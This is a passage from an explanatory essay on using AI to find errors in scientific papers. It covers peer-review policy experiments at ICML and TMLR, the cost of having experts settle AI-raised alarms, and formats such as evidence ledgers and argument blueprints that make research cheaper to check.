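Giving reviewers an AI assistant may not be enough to change what they decide. ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with over 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, randomly assigned some of them either a ban on language models or a policy allowing limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the choice of policy had almost no effect on decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence, although reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer under the permissive policy. In a later survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, so the experiment may understate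 the effect of AI. It also doesn't show whether the permitted help saved time.

Journals have begun to add AI checks as well. In July 2026, the machine-learning journal TMLR began an experiment in which every submission receives an AI review of its soundness only, alongside the human reviews. The month before, it had announced annual submission quotas for authors, so it is trying both to speed up checking and to slow down production.

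### Who settles the alarms?

Having authors check the possible errors that AI flags in their own papers avoids much of the backlog, because the number of people available to check grows with the number of papers. Google's Paper Assistant Tool works this way. ICLR offered it to authors for a week in September 2026, and reviewers could not see its reports. *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier survey of ICML authors, 31% of respondents with experimental results said the tool's feedback had prompted them to run new experiments.

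An author who knows the work may resolve an alarm in five minutes instead of 20. A paper with five alarms would then take its author 25 minutes, which is little to ask of someone who wants to publish it. Authors can also correct an error before anyone else relies on it.

Authors can judge reported errors only if they understand their papers, and will help only if they want to know what is wrong with them. An editor of TMLR invited authors to discuss ten submissions that the journal was about to reject without review. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their work. These ten were not typical submissions, but they show that having a named author doesn't guarantee that anyone can judge whether a reported error is real. Fully automated projects such as APE may have nobody who knows each paper well.

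Corrections are much slower after publication. Editors acted on fewer than 10% of Health Nerd's comments on PubPeer, and Allison's group waited 11 months for one decision. Neither example is a random sample of reported errors, so the usual rate could be higher or lower. OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematics manuscripts within a day of releasing them, which shows that a producer who controls the publication and accepts the error can act quickly.

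### Falling prices and scarce judgement

Optimists can point out that the lowest price of finding half the errors on CRED fell about 90-fold in a year, and that models often get better at checking papers as they get better at writing them. The low rate of incorrect claims in King and Worthington's AI reviews could also mean fewer false alarms to dismiss.

Cheaper scans alone would now save little. At AAAI's price of $1 per paper, scanning all of arXiv's October submissions would cost about $42,000. If an expert's time costs $60 an hour, having experts check whether the alarms are real errors would cost $4.2 million. A 90-fold fall in the price of scanning would cut the total cost by about 1%.

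Better models could make a larger difference by raising fewer false alarms and settling more of the real ones without human help. Ma doubts this will be enough, because better generation lets one person produce many more papers, while someone has to apply better verification to each paper separately. At AAAI, one system reviewed nearly 23,000 papers in a day, which weakens this argument as it applies to scanning. The argument is stronger for alarms that need an expert, who can settle only one at a time.

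Ma also points out that paper mills, which sell fake or low-quality papers, don't have to use the most reliable models. If they don't, improvements in the best AI producers would do little to reduce the number of bad papers. This suggests that checkers will still have work to do, but careless papers may also be the easiest to reject.

The best-known pessimistic argument is that scientists already produce more papers than they can absorb. In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor write that the rate of publication rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while scientific progress stayed constant or slowed. They compare using AI to produce more papers with adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. Researchers can follow only a limited number of papers, so a large increase in new ones may make them rely more on already well-known work.

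They acknowledge that their evidence about progress is uncertain. One measure counts a paper as disruptive if later papers cite it without citing its sources, but AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was not disruptive by that measure. A commenter also objects that the essay, published in July 2025, is about the language models of that time, while AI companies are making predictions about much more capable future systems. The best checkers already find far more errors than they did then.

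The argument about attention applies even if a perfect checker removes every wrong paper, because researchers might still have too many correct ones to read. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that science offers few incentives to correct flawed results. A researcher may lose nothing by ignoring an error in an old paper, whereas a software company that ignores bugs may lose customers. The slow response to errors reported after publication is consistent with this. Narayanan and Kapoor still see a use for AI checkers and recommend building tools that find errors in scientific code.

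An economic model by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu also supports a pessimistic answer. In the model, which Murray describes in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, human capacity to verify AI's work remains scarce as production becomes cheap. People learn to judge work partly by doing it, so if AI takes over junior jobs, fewer people will gain that experience. Catalini, Hui and Wu cite a fall of about 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI.

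AAAI nearly tripled its committee in a single year, so the number of reviewers isn't fixed. But Biswas and colleagues warn that rapid recruitment may bring in less experienced people. Inexperience matters less when an alarm comes with clear evidence than when judging it requires years of experience in the field. The figures therefore support the pessimists most strongly on correction and on alarms that need specialist judgement, and least on scanning.

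Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also treats validating AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders. Its solution may have to start before a checker sees a paper, because experts spend much of their time working out what the producer did.

### Research that is cheap to check

Producers can do some of the checker's work in advance by recording how they reached each result. The table shows four ways to do this.

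| What the producer supplies | Cost to the producer | Errors that become easier to find | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete logs | Little if software saves them automatically; more if people record them by hand | Numbers from the wrong run, experiments that never took place | A badly designed experiment with accurate logs |
| Runnable code and data | Time to organise files, document software and protect participants' privacy | Results that don't come out again, and bugs if someone reads the code | Unnoticed bugs that recur on every run, confounding |
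| A link from every claim to its evidence | Extra writing or computing for each number, citation and conclusion | Mismatched numbers, citation errors, claims that go too far | Faulty evidence, limits that nobody thought to list |
| A map of the whole argument | Expert judgement about how to divide it up | Unsupported claims, circular reasoning | Missing assumptions, false evidence |

Logs and code are easiest to supply when AI agents do the work on a computer, because the files already exist. Human researchers often fail to share them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had pledged to share data and code, and 93% of those authors did not. Journals and conferences may therefore have to require the files and check that they work before accepting a paper.

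An AI system can also link its claims to evidence as it writes. In *Scientist Crew*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) built a team of 30 AI agents that turns a finished study into a paper. For every number, an agent writes a few lines of Python that recalculate it from the raw results. Another agent records which claims the data support, and an auditor compares each citation with the abstract of the cited paper. Ordinary code checks whatever it can and returns any problem to the agent that caused it.

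Over five runs, these checks stopped 85 errors, many of them in layout or formatting, and raised eight false alarms. In one finished paper, rerunning the recipes reproduced all 107 numbers that had them, so a reader who doubts one of those numbers can rerun its recipe instead of searching through the files.

The team's extra work didn't clearly lead to fewer errors. Two people checked two papers by the team and three by a single AI agent. They found one wrong number among 618, in a paper by the single agent. For the two studies that both systems wrote up, each system averaged 1.5 errors per paper, although the team generated about 90 times as much output text. There were too few papers, and the studies were too simple, to show which system is more accurate.

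Most of the remaining errors were claims that went further than the evidence. One paper by the team stated that mislabelled data makes "linear classifiers" less accurate, but the study had tested only one kind, logistic regression. The auditor accepted a similar sentence because it could link the sentence to a true claim about logistic regression in the ledger. Nguyen and Bagci then added a list of broader conclusions that the study had not tested. With this list, the auditor caught four of the five exaggerated claims, up from three. The researchers had already seen all five when they made this change, so the improvement may not carry over to other papers.

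In the survey of home working, recipes would catch the impossible average of 8.6 but reproduce the coding bug. The ledger could record that the data come from a single firm, which would stop the paper from generalizing to everyone. Seniority would be missing from the ledger unless somebody thought to add it.

Ma proposes a more detailed format called a blueprint, which shows a paper's argument as a network. Claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions are separate points in the network, connected by relations such as "supports" and "contradicts". The idea comes from a tool that mathematicians use to divide long proofs into small steps before checking them in Lean. Outside mathematics, no program can certify each step, so a blueprint only makes the steps easier to inspect.

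In the survey's blueprint, the claim that home working makes people happier would depend on the difference between the two groups and on the assumption that they were otherwise similar. One reviewer could attach an objection about seniority to that assumption while another checked the calculation. The author would then have to answer the objection or weaken the claim. In an ordinary paper, each reviewer would first have to work out that the argument depends on the assumption, which the author may never have written down.

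Ma's prototype also runs about a dozen automatic checks. For example, one warns the author if a claim is marked "supported" but nothing in the network supports it. The prototype can't verify that the evidence is true, or detect whether the author has hidden the hardest part of the argument inside one large step. Someone who wants to mislead readers can generate a convincing blueprint, though its separate commitments may be easier to challenge than a page of prose.

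Nobody has yet measured how long blueprints take to write or how much checking time they save. If a blueprint takes an author ten hours to write and saves each careful reader one hour, it saves time overall only when the paper has more than ten careful readers. Many papers have only a few, all of them referees. AI could write the blueprint in less of the author's time, but then someone would have to check that it matches the research. Ma also warns that journals might demand more from authors without reducing the burden on reviewers.

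Formats like these help most with the alarms that are already easiest to settle. In the example of 1,000 papers, suppose 60% of the 5,000 alarms concern numbers, code or citations, and better records reduce the time for each from 20 minutes to two. The rest concern matters that need judgement, such as confounding, and still take 20 minutes each. The total falls from 1,670 hours to about 770, and the alarms that need judgement account for 87% of it. Even if the other alarms took no time, the experts would still need about 670 hours a month, more than twice what two of them can supply.
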